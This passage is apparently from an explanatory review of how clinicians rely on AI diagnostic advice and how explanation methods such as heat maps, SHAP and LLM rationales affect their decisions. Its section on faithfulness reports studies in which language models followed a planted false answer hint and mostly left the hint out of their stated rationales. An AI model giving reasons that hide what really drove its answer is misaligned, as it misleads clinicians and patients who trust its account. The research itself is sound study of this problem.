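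Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones, which had errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. After adjustment the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the gap in those cases must have been about twice as large. The course did not fully protect these physicians from the errors, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It also had no group without AI.

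Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If this holds generally, some of what researchers call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice, which hospitals have always had to manage when a consultant gives a junior doctor a wrong opinion.

Errors of omission are harder to study, because researchers have to catch clinicians not noticing something. One team tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these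 cancers less often and for less time with prompts. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that the area was clear. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors and studied only ten readers. The result still matters for software design, because a system that only adds marks to an image can seem harmless.

### When the advice is right

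Participants in Hedman and colleagues' study had far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. On 1,530 occasions, a participant had a wrong diagnosis and then saw the right one. In 746 of these (49%), the participant's second answer was still wrong. This figure is less certain than the 54%, because the published counts add up to an accuracy of 70% with AI, but the study reports 75%. If all the missing correct answers belong in this group, the rate would be about a third. On either figure, participants missed many more correct diagnoses through under-reliance than through over-reliance.

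They had some excuse, since nobody had told them how accurate the AI was. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) describes a much larger experiment, in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Unlike the earlier participants, these radiologists saw the AI's track record and 50 example cases before starting. Depending on the round, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. A panel of five chest specialists supplied the reference answers, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

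The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they used it, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help them.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Their model is a version of Bayes' rule with an exponent on each term:

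odds after = (own odds)^d × (AI's likelihood ratio)^b

Giving both sources full weight would mean d = 1 and b = 1. The estimates were d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so the radiologists kept most of their own opinion but used only about a quarter of the AI's evidence on the logarithmic scale. For the man with the cough, these weights give odds of about 0.51, so the doctor would end up at 34% instead of 68%.

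If this were their only mistake, the AI would still have helped, though less than it could have, because even too small a move in the right direction brings a person closer to the truth. The harm came from the double counting described earlier. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the AI's probability as new evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had read.

Treating an AI's estimate as separate evidence can lead a clinician to adjust her own in the wrong direction. In an invented example, a condition is present in 10% of patients, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and thinks the probability is 50%, and the AI gives 30%. Taken as separate evidence, 30% seems to support her suspicion because it is well above 10%, so she raises her estimate. But the AI's estimate is based on the same X-ray that made her suspicious, and because the AI is usually more accurate than she is,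 she should in most cases lower hers. On average, the radiologists in the experiment made this error when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, raising their estimates where the correct calculation would have lowered them.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. It helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled the condition out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to better combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Whether a hospital may leave a case to software alone is also a legal question. Perfectly combining the radiologist's and the AI's assessments would have raised the AUC from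 the AI's 0.85 to 0.88, a modest gain.

The algorithm in that experiment dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities. LLMs write out their reasoning, which might make good advice easier to accept. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran the first prominent test, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Late in 2023, they gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources. The score covered the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next tests to order.

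In this trial, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

The trial didn't measure whether the missing 16 points came from physicians turning down good advice. A physician who asks GPT-4 a narrow question gets a narrow answer, which may not include the diagnosis she is assumed to have rejected. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model's solo run, while 29 of the 50 physicians used the chatbot less than once a month or had never used it. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it gave points for writing out supporting and opposing findings, which an LLM does quickly but which takes a physician minutes she may not have.

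Later interviews support the idea that physicians ask too little. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with an LLM. On their own, the clinicians used it to look things up and to confirm what they already thought. They would scan a long answer for one reassuring detail and move on. When the researchers had them write a referral note to a specialist and use it as the prompt, the clinicians engaged more deeply with the model's answers. The sample is too small to show how common the habit is, but it would explain how clinicians can miss an answer that the model is able to give.

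### Models alone, clinicians alone and the two together

Rahdari and colleagues describe a second randomized trial, in which GPT-4 did help physicians. The 92 participants answered questions about managing patients, such as which tests to order, which treatments to start and how to balance the risks. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and spent longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it.

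A group led from Harvard and Stanford then gave the cases from both trials to o1-preview, an OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, report these median scores:

| Cases | Physicians without AI | Physicians with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
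| Diagnosis (6 cases) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Management (5 cases) | 34% | 41% | 42% | 86% |

On diagnosis, the model's lead over physicians with GPT-4 could be due to chance, because six cases give little statistical power (the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 39 percentage points). On management, the lead was about 42 points, with an interval entirely above zero (25 to 60). Within about a year, models had gone from roughly matching their users to scoring twice as high.

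The same group also tested o1 on real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses when the patient arrived, after an emergency doctor's first assessment, and at admission to hospital. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and for more than 80% of the lists they couldn't tell whether the source was a human or an AI.

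The final results appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that, for 76 patients, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it on arrival in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. o1's lead shrank as more information became available. In the preprint, which used a slightly different set of 79 patients, the scores at admission were 79.7% for o1 and 75.9% and 68.4% for the physicians.

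This is stronger evidence than written exam cases provide, because the model worked from the hospital's own untidy records, but it still isn't a test of emergency medicine. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that doctors in an emergency department mostly have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and that a precise diagnosis may come later. The model and the physicians it was compared with also worked from text alone, so neither could see the patient.

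None of the physicians in this research used o1 or o1-preview, so the table has no column for physicians with the newer model, which a hospital would most want to see. Trials of LLMs with clinicians have lagged behind model releases. The 2025 trial in Pakistan used GPT-4o, and even o1 is now two years old.

The trials have become more realistic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from 2026, tested an AI that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions. It also found signs of over-reliance. Based on earlier work, the paper suggests that physicians gain more from LLMs when they have had training in AI or when the software is built for working through a case together. A benefit from training would be consistent with the Pakistani trial if training helps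 physicians make better use of good answers but doesn't help them spot bad ones.

By the end of 2024, it was well established that a strong model can diagnose written cases better than physicians. It is much less clear how much patients benefit when a physician uses the model's advice. The finding that GPT-4 gave no benefit is too old to settle the question. A physician with a current model could do better than those in 2023 simply by accepting its answers more often, but she would then also accept more of its errors. A comparison of average scores would not show whether she could tell the correct answers from the errors.

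### What shifts reliance

Experience seems to help clinicians resist wrong advice, though less than one might hope. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as novices, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging, found a strong protective effect of further training, but the group was too small to establish the size of that effect.

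Hedman and colleagues write that their most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", but their own figures contradict this. On the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among physicians with at least 11 years of practice. Among students it fell from 35% to 17%, a slightly smaller drop in percentage points. The claim appears to rest on an index that divides the number of people who gave way to wrong advice by the number who held firm. A value below 1 means only that fewer than half gave way. The index was 0.9 for the most experienced physicians, which means 47% of them gave way, and 1.4 for students, which means 58% did.

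Agarwal and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis of their radiologists in which neither years of practice nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted how much they gained from AI. Another study they cite found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy realistically. This makes sense, since choosing between two opinions requires knowing how reliable each is, and a doctor may have been told more about the software's error rate than about her own.

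Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse. Van Zyl reports that reviews from 2025 found automation bias to be more common when people had to decide quickly. But there is little direct evidence from clinicians. The eardrum study allowed 30 seconds per photograph and the Pakistani trial about 12 minutes per case, but neither compared different time limits.

A related factor is how hard the advice is to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez uses the same idea to explain why AI has helped in breast screening and colonoscopy more clearly than in open-ended diagnosis. If software circles a spot on an image, the doctor can look at the spot. If it names a rare disease, she may have to redo the whole diagnosis to find out whether it is right,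 and if she had time for that she would need the software less. (Explanations are supposed to make checking easier, and whether they do is a separate question.)

Clinicians also adjust how much they verify a system's advice as they learn how well it performs, according to research mentioned by Rahdari and colleagues. Dratsch and colleagues used this effect by beginning with ten correct suggestions, but they had no comparison group that saw early mistakes, so it is unclear how much those ten mattered. Relying on a system's record is sensible up to a point, but a good record describes the average case. A system can be excellent on ordinary pneumonia and poor on tuberculosis, and a doctor who sees pneumonia every day and tuberculosis once a year will judge the system by how it handles pneumonia.

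It is also hard to keep checking when errors are rare. Suppose a clinician takes three minutes to check each of the software's suggestions independently. When 12 suggestions in 40 are wrong, as in the mammography experiment, she finds an error for every ten minutes of checking. When one in 100 is wrong, she finds one every five hours. Few people would keep that up, especially in a busy clinic.

More accurate software can lead to fewer mistakes even if clinicians follow a larger share of its wrong suggestions. If 300 suggestions in 1,000 are wrong and clinicians follow half of them, they make 150 mistakes. If only 10 in 1,000 are wrong and clinicians follow nine of them, they make nine mistakes, even though the share of wrong suggestions they follow has risen from 50% to 90%. But their checking now prevents only one mistake per 1,000 suggestions, down from 150, and if they also reject a few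 pieces of good advice, it does more harm than good.

These numbers are hypothetical because the experiments don't cover the second clinic. The advice was wrong one time in seven in the eardrum study, three times in ten in the mammography study and half the time in the Pakistani trial's altered group. Researchers plant errors this often because, with software that is wrong once in 100 cases, they would need 10,000 readings to observe how clinicians respond to 100 errors.

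## How explanation methods work and what they are expected to do

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model that drafts radiology reports, says an explanation should let readers trace why the model gave an answer, judge how reliable the answer is, and learn the model's strengths and weaknesses. The developers call their explanation methods "exploratory".

### Help and persuasion

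Developers expect an explanation to show the clinician roughly why the system produced its output. They expect her to compare those reasons with her medical knowledge and with the patient, then accept the advice if the reasons make sense and reject it if they don't. If software reports pneumonia and a heat map highlights the cloudy base of the left lung, she has some reason to agree. If the map instead highlights the metal "L" that marks the left side of the X-ray, she has good reason not to agree.

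One test of an explanation is whether it leads clinicians to accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often. If they accept both more often, or both less often, the explanation has only made them more trusting or more wary, without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

Average accuracy can't replace this test. Take the earlier example of software that gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and compare two invented explanations:

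| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 680 |
| Explanation A | 80% | 35% | 785 |
| Explanation B | 85% | 65% | 800 |

Explanation B produces more correct decisions than explanation A, even though A helps and B persuades, because the software's advice is right 90% of the time and clinicians follow it more often with B. If the same software were right only 60% of the time at another hospital, A would lead to 740 correct decisions and B to 650.

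Something like explanation B turned up in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In one of its experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with software that was right on 10 of every 12. When the software was right, seeing its prediction and confidence raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and adding a rationale written by an LLM increased the gain to 13.4. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points without the rationale and 21.1 with it. There were only two possible answers, so these figures mean that people followed the software more in both cases. On average, the LLM rationales still gave the largest improvement of any explanation tested. (Primary care physicians, who had a harder task, reacted differently.)

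### Heat maps and similar cases

Most explanations of image software are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them for a model that nobody can read directly, often called a black box. Heat maps are the best-known kind. Many image models contain a set of pattern detectors, each of which produces a coarse grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM, a common method, turns these grids into a heat map:

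1. It takes the model's score for one diagnosis, such as pneumonia.
2. It calculates how much that score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly.
3. It adds the grids together, giving more weight to those with a larger effect on the score.
4. It keeps the areas where the total is positive, stretches the result over the X-ray and colours it.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven saliency methods with human experts at locating abnormalities, and all seven did significantly worse. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but it fell furthest behind the experts on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, perhaps partly because its grid is coarse. When a heat map highlights the wrong area, the method may be misrepresenting the model, or the model may have relied on the wrong part of the image. The doctor should respond differently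 in each case but cannot tell from the heat map alone which one it is.

Another approach is to show similar past cases. The software converts every image in its library into a list of numbers, does the same for the new image, and retrieves the ones whose numbers are closest. This suits dermatologists and radiologists, who already learn by comparing images. But the choice of cases matters. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' study, the display showed only similar images with the same label as the prediction, so if the software mistook a mole for a melanoma, the user saw a row of melanomas that looked like the mole. A display of the closest images, whatever their diagnosis, could have included some moles and given the user a reason to doubt the prediction.

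### Feature attribution, with a worked example

When a model makes a prediction from a patient's record, the usual explanation divides that prediction among the facts that went into it. The most widely used method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each contributed.

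A model might predict sepsis from a patient's age and blood level of lactate, which builds up when tissues get too little oxygen.

| Information used | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Lactate only | 25% |
| Age only | 15% |
| Both | 40% |

Age and lactate together raise the risk by 30 percentage points, from 10% to 40%. Lactate's share of that increase depends on which is added first. Adding lactate first raises the risk by 15 points, from 10% to 25%, while adding it after age raises the risk by 25 points, from 15% to 40%. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so lactate gets 20 points. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so it gets 10, and the two values add up to the full 30 points.

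With n features, the same averaging gives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where φᵢ is the share of feature i, S runs through every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f is the prediction from a given set. With two features, each bracket of factorials equals ½, which is the plain average above.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a prediction among its features that has all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a good argument for preferring Shapley values to other divisions. But exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since 30 features form more than a billion sets. Software therefore estimates the shares from a sample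 of these sets. Most models also can't run with a value missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients, often assuming that the features are independent. It may then pair a very high lactate with the blood pressure of a healthy person, a combination that is very rare in the model's training data.

A screen that reads "lactate +20, age +10" also doesn't show how the two factors interact. On their own, lactate and age would add 15 and 5 points. The other 10 points come from the combination, and the method splits them equally between the two without showing that it has done so. The numbers don't show cause either. A treatment that lowers the patient's lactate won't necessarily lower her risk by 20 points, because lactate may be only a sign of what is making her ill. The numbers also don't show whether the prediction is right. If her true risk is 5%, the shares still add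 up to the model's 40%.

An older method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, for instance a clinical note with some of the words deleted, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The clinician sees the words that count most in this formula. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a simple formula like this may not accurately explain the original model.

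### Counterfactuals and models simple enough to read

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have altered the output, such as "With a lactate of 2 instead of 4, there would have been no alert." The software finds it by searching for small changes that flip the result. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) suggests that this could suit physicians particularly well, because it helps them reconstruct how a person might have reasoned and decide whether they agree. There are usually many such changes, and an unrestricted search may return impossible ones, such as making an 80-year-old woman 45, so the designers have to decide which are worth showing. Like a Shapley value, a counterfactual describes the model and doesn't predict what would happen to the patient if her lactate fell.

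Some models need no separate explanation. A doctor can follow a short decision tree step by step, or add up a risk score that gives two points for age over 75 and one for high blood pressure. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stroke model that was as easy to read as the scores doctors already used and matched the accuracy of the best machine learning methods.

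### Rationales written by language models

An LLM can write a rationale the same way it writes any other text, and its explanations can take different forms. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with radiologists, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 diagnose the same patients in three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a step-by-step rationale.

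One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and growths in her liver. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread when it was asked to explain step by step, but when asked for a list, it put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma. The kind of explanation requested can therefore change the diagnosis as well as the explanation.

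The correct answer also came with a bad reason. The rationale listed the surgical removal of the eye, done partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis, under the heading "Pathological Confirmation". But the case description contained no result from that tissue, so nothing had been confirmed. A radiologist could notice the mistake by checking this step against the case, but would probably feel reassured after reading only the headings.

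### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model arrived at its output. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and separates it from correctness, because a model can give a correct answer along with reasons that played no part in producing it. A faithful explanation can also look absurd, which would be useful because it would warn the doctor that something had gone wrong.

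Unfaithful explanations often look plausible. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) mentions a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for models that had never been trained. In the dermatology experiment, one model made the diagnosis and GPT-4V, a separate LLM that could read images, wrote the rationale. GPT-4V had no access to the first model's reasons and could only argue for that model's diagnosis. When the first model mistook an irregular mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was irregular enough to make the rationale believable.

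The reasons an LLM gives for its own answer may not be the ones that produced it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025 that now have successors. The models answered 100 medical exam questions and gave up to five reasons for each answer, quoting the passage that each reason relied on. When the researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

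The other 90% of reasons may still have been genuine. One question described a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited disease. Without the silver hair, the blood cells are still enough to make the diagnosis, so a good doctor who had used both clues would keep her answer too. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter.

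In their other experiment, the researchers added a false hint to the question, such as "The correct answer is option B." The models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their rationales, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. This result is harder to dismiss than the previous one because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. An exam hint is artificial, but a referral letter containing the phrase "probably a pulled muscle" could have a similar effect. The doctor would then read clinical reasons for a diagnosis that came from the letter.

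Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar deletion test on six mostly smaller models and 150 questions. Removing a concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Their averages for the six models imply that rewording the questions without removing any information changed the answer almost as often, 22.5% of the time. Much of the 23.3% could therefore be ordinary instability in the models' answers.

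Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%). They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But the instability described above might also explain the difference. Models are less consistent on hard questions, where they make more mistakes, so almost any edit is more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one.

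*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines models' rationales as well as their answers. The researchers changed clinically meaningful details in exam questions, for example by reversing a negation or swapping "mild" for "severe". Across 11 open models, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the rationale. When a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to ask about chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B's rationale still described how to treat the acute form. Keeping the original answer was often reasonable, because it usually remained defensible after an edit, and some edits, such as a change of age, might not need a mention in the rationale. But a rationale that discusses a different condition from the one in the question is not based on a careful reading of it. Most of these models were small or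 old, and the researchers couldn't run this test on the three commercial models in their study because the reasoning text was unavailable.

### Reasons that a clinician can't use

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may be of little use to a doctor. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a heat map that highlights a kidney. The doctor recognises the kidney but can't tell whether the model responded to its shape, its brightness or a flaw in the image at the same spot. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) calls this an "interpretability gap". The method shows which features mattered but not why, so the clinician supplies a reason herself and tends to assume that it also explains the model's output.

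The gap is narrower for patient records because a blood sugar value, unlike a pixel, has a meaning of its own. Cinà and colleagues point out that a doctor might reject a prediction after seeing that the model had treated a worrying lab result as harmless. The explanation then works as intended, but only if she knows more about the lab result than the model has captured. That is plausible for a single blood test and less so for a pattern across forty.

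The doctor also needs time to read an explanation and check it against the scan. The step-by-step rationales in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment averaged 189 words, which takes most of a minute just to read. A doctor in a hurry may notice only that the text sounds sensible, which is a poor guide because LLMs write fluently whether or not they are right. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) cites several studies in which plausible explanations led people to rely too much on wrong predictions.

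### The dispute over explaining black boxes

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) called explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's write-up of a talk by Ghassemi, still recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. An auditor who looks at 1,000 heat maps may find that 200 of them highlight a metal marker, whereas a doctor who sees one such map can't tell whether it is a fluke.

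In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues (2021) conclude that a legal duty to explain the black boxes already in use would in practice be a duty to provide post hoc explanations. They think these explanations offer only the appearance of understanding.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for replacing black boxes with models that people can read from the start. She reasons that an explanation which matched the black box in every case would be an equivalent model, making the original unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the doctor doesn't know where. This is persuasive for records with a few dozen meaningful entries, and the stroke model suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small. It is less persuasive for X-rays, because nobody has a short list of rules that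 turns millions of pixels into a diagnosis.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that people don't hold human experts to this standard. A consultant's account of why she suspected a tumour may not match what went on in her brain, yet colleagues find it useful. In their view, an approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs, justify her decision and explain it to the patient. It may also help her contest the output, because it gives her a specific reason to dispute instead of only a number. They cite an experiment in which radiologists with heat maps were more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones, as the test for help requires.

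But the comparison with human experts has a weakness. A doctor can question a consultant, knows her record and can expect her to say "I'm not sure, it just looked odd." The LLMs that left the false hint out of their rationales gave no such signal.

Cinà and colleagues also defend explanations as a tool for oversight. Developers can use them to discard a clinically implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial, and they can reveal when a model relies on something irrelevant. In a well-known example, software that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. But Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a study in which explanations did not reliably expose faults that nobody already suspected, which are the ones an auditor most needs to find.

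Fok and Weld (2023) think much of this argument should concern verifiability instead of faithfulness. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. In their example, software reports that there is a way through a maze, and the user must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the software also draws the path, she can check in seconds that it crosses no walls. This check works even if the software didn't find the path in the way the drawing suggests, so faithfulness hardly matters for this purpose.

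To support this, Fok and Weld compiled 29 experimental results, most of them from outside medicine. In 21, people using explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but the AI's recommendation and confidence score had worked just as well without an explanation. In the five clear successes, the explanations let users check the answer, for example by showing the passage of text that contained it. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations were checkable, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks. They also note that readable models have not led to significantly better decisions than post hoc explanations, which counts against the idea that Rudin's remedy of using readable models would be enough in patient care.

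How much a doctor can check depends on the kind of claim. If a rationale includes a potassium level of 6.1 and a link to the patient's lab report, she can verify the number with one click. If it cites a guideline against using a drug, she can open the guideline. But no explanation lets her check today a prediction that a patient has a 40% chance of dying within a year. She can only examine the model's record on similar patients.

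Some clinicians seem to want information about the model as a whole. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the model had learned from, how well it performed on measures relevant to their decisions, and when not to use it. The interviews were partly about documents that describe whole models, which probably made these answers more likely. Still, a doctor who learns that a model's training data included almost nobody over 80 has a concrete reason to distrust its prediction for an 86-year-old patient, and a Shapley value would not have given her that reason.

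## What explanations did to clinicians' decisions in experiments

Researchers need to test a system that is sometimes wrong to find out whether an explanation helps clinicians or only persuades them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covers only cases in which the advice was correct, so the improvement it reports could have come from real help or from persuasion alone. The more useful experiments include wrong advice, and in one of them researchers deliberately built a faulty model.

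### Heat maps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations work as a safeguard against faulty models, as regulators had suggested. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part.

Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Two cases had no AI predictions, to measure baseline accuracy. Six had predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

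One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the fault to be obvious.

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it rose or fell, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

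| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have undone more than half of the harm or none of it, but almost certainly not all of it. They don't seem to have made the clinicians more gullible, since accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps for both models.

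The Hospitalist reports that the harm came mainly from a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. To avoid this with the help of a heat map, a clinician had to notice that the bright areas were in the wrong place, realise that the model was responding to something other than disease, and then judge the case as if she had never seen the prediction. Jabbour described the first difficulty, saying that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A heat map doesn't name the feature the model is using, such as age. The ribs also lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, so someone who expected the map to make sense could have mistaken a highlighted rib for a highlighted lung.

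Radiologists might have done better than the participants, who treat such patients but don't specialize in reading X-rays. The participants were also younger than average for their profession.

### Four displays for lay people

In 2024, Xu and colleagues ran dermatology experiments comparing more kinds of explanation with two very different groups. They circulated the results in December 2025. *Nature Medicine* published them on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

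The 623 lay participants tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and each saw one of four displays. The first showed only the model's prediction and confidence. The other three added a heat map, similar images or a rationale written by an LLM. Participants were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. They would have been right 83.3% of the time if they had always copied the model. The table gives the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

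| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With LLM rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the bare prediction, the LLM rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Heat maps and similar images had the same two effects, but weaker. Both kinds of explanation persuaded people to follow the AI without helping them judge whether it was right. The rationale's two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 58% of the time, because 4.8 × 0.58 is roughly 6.5 × 0.42. With more accurate software, the rationale would raise average accuracy, provided people reacted to it in the same way.

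The differences between displays are less certain than they appear in the table. In the team's statistical model, showing the rationale reduced performance by an additional 4.8 points when the AI was wrong, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

Three dermatologists' ratings of the explanations provide better evidence of persuasion. When the prediction was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy rose 11.7 points more with an LLM rationale than with a heat map (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 19.2). Participants seem to have responded more to the prose than to the information it gave about the mole.

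The prompt for GPT-4V, which wrote the rationales, may have contributed. The researchers told the model to list only criteria it was certain of, which left it no way to express doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the rationales sound confident. A prompt that also asked for evidence against the diagnosis might have had a different effect.

### The same displays for physicians

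The 153 primary care physicians, who had six years of experience on average, had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, without knowing the patient's age or history. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

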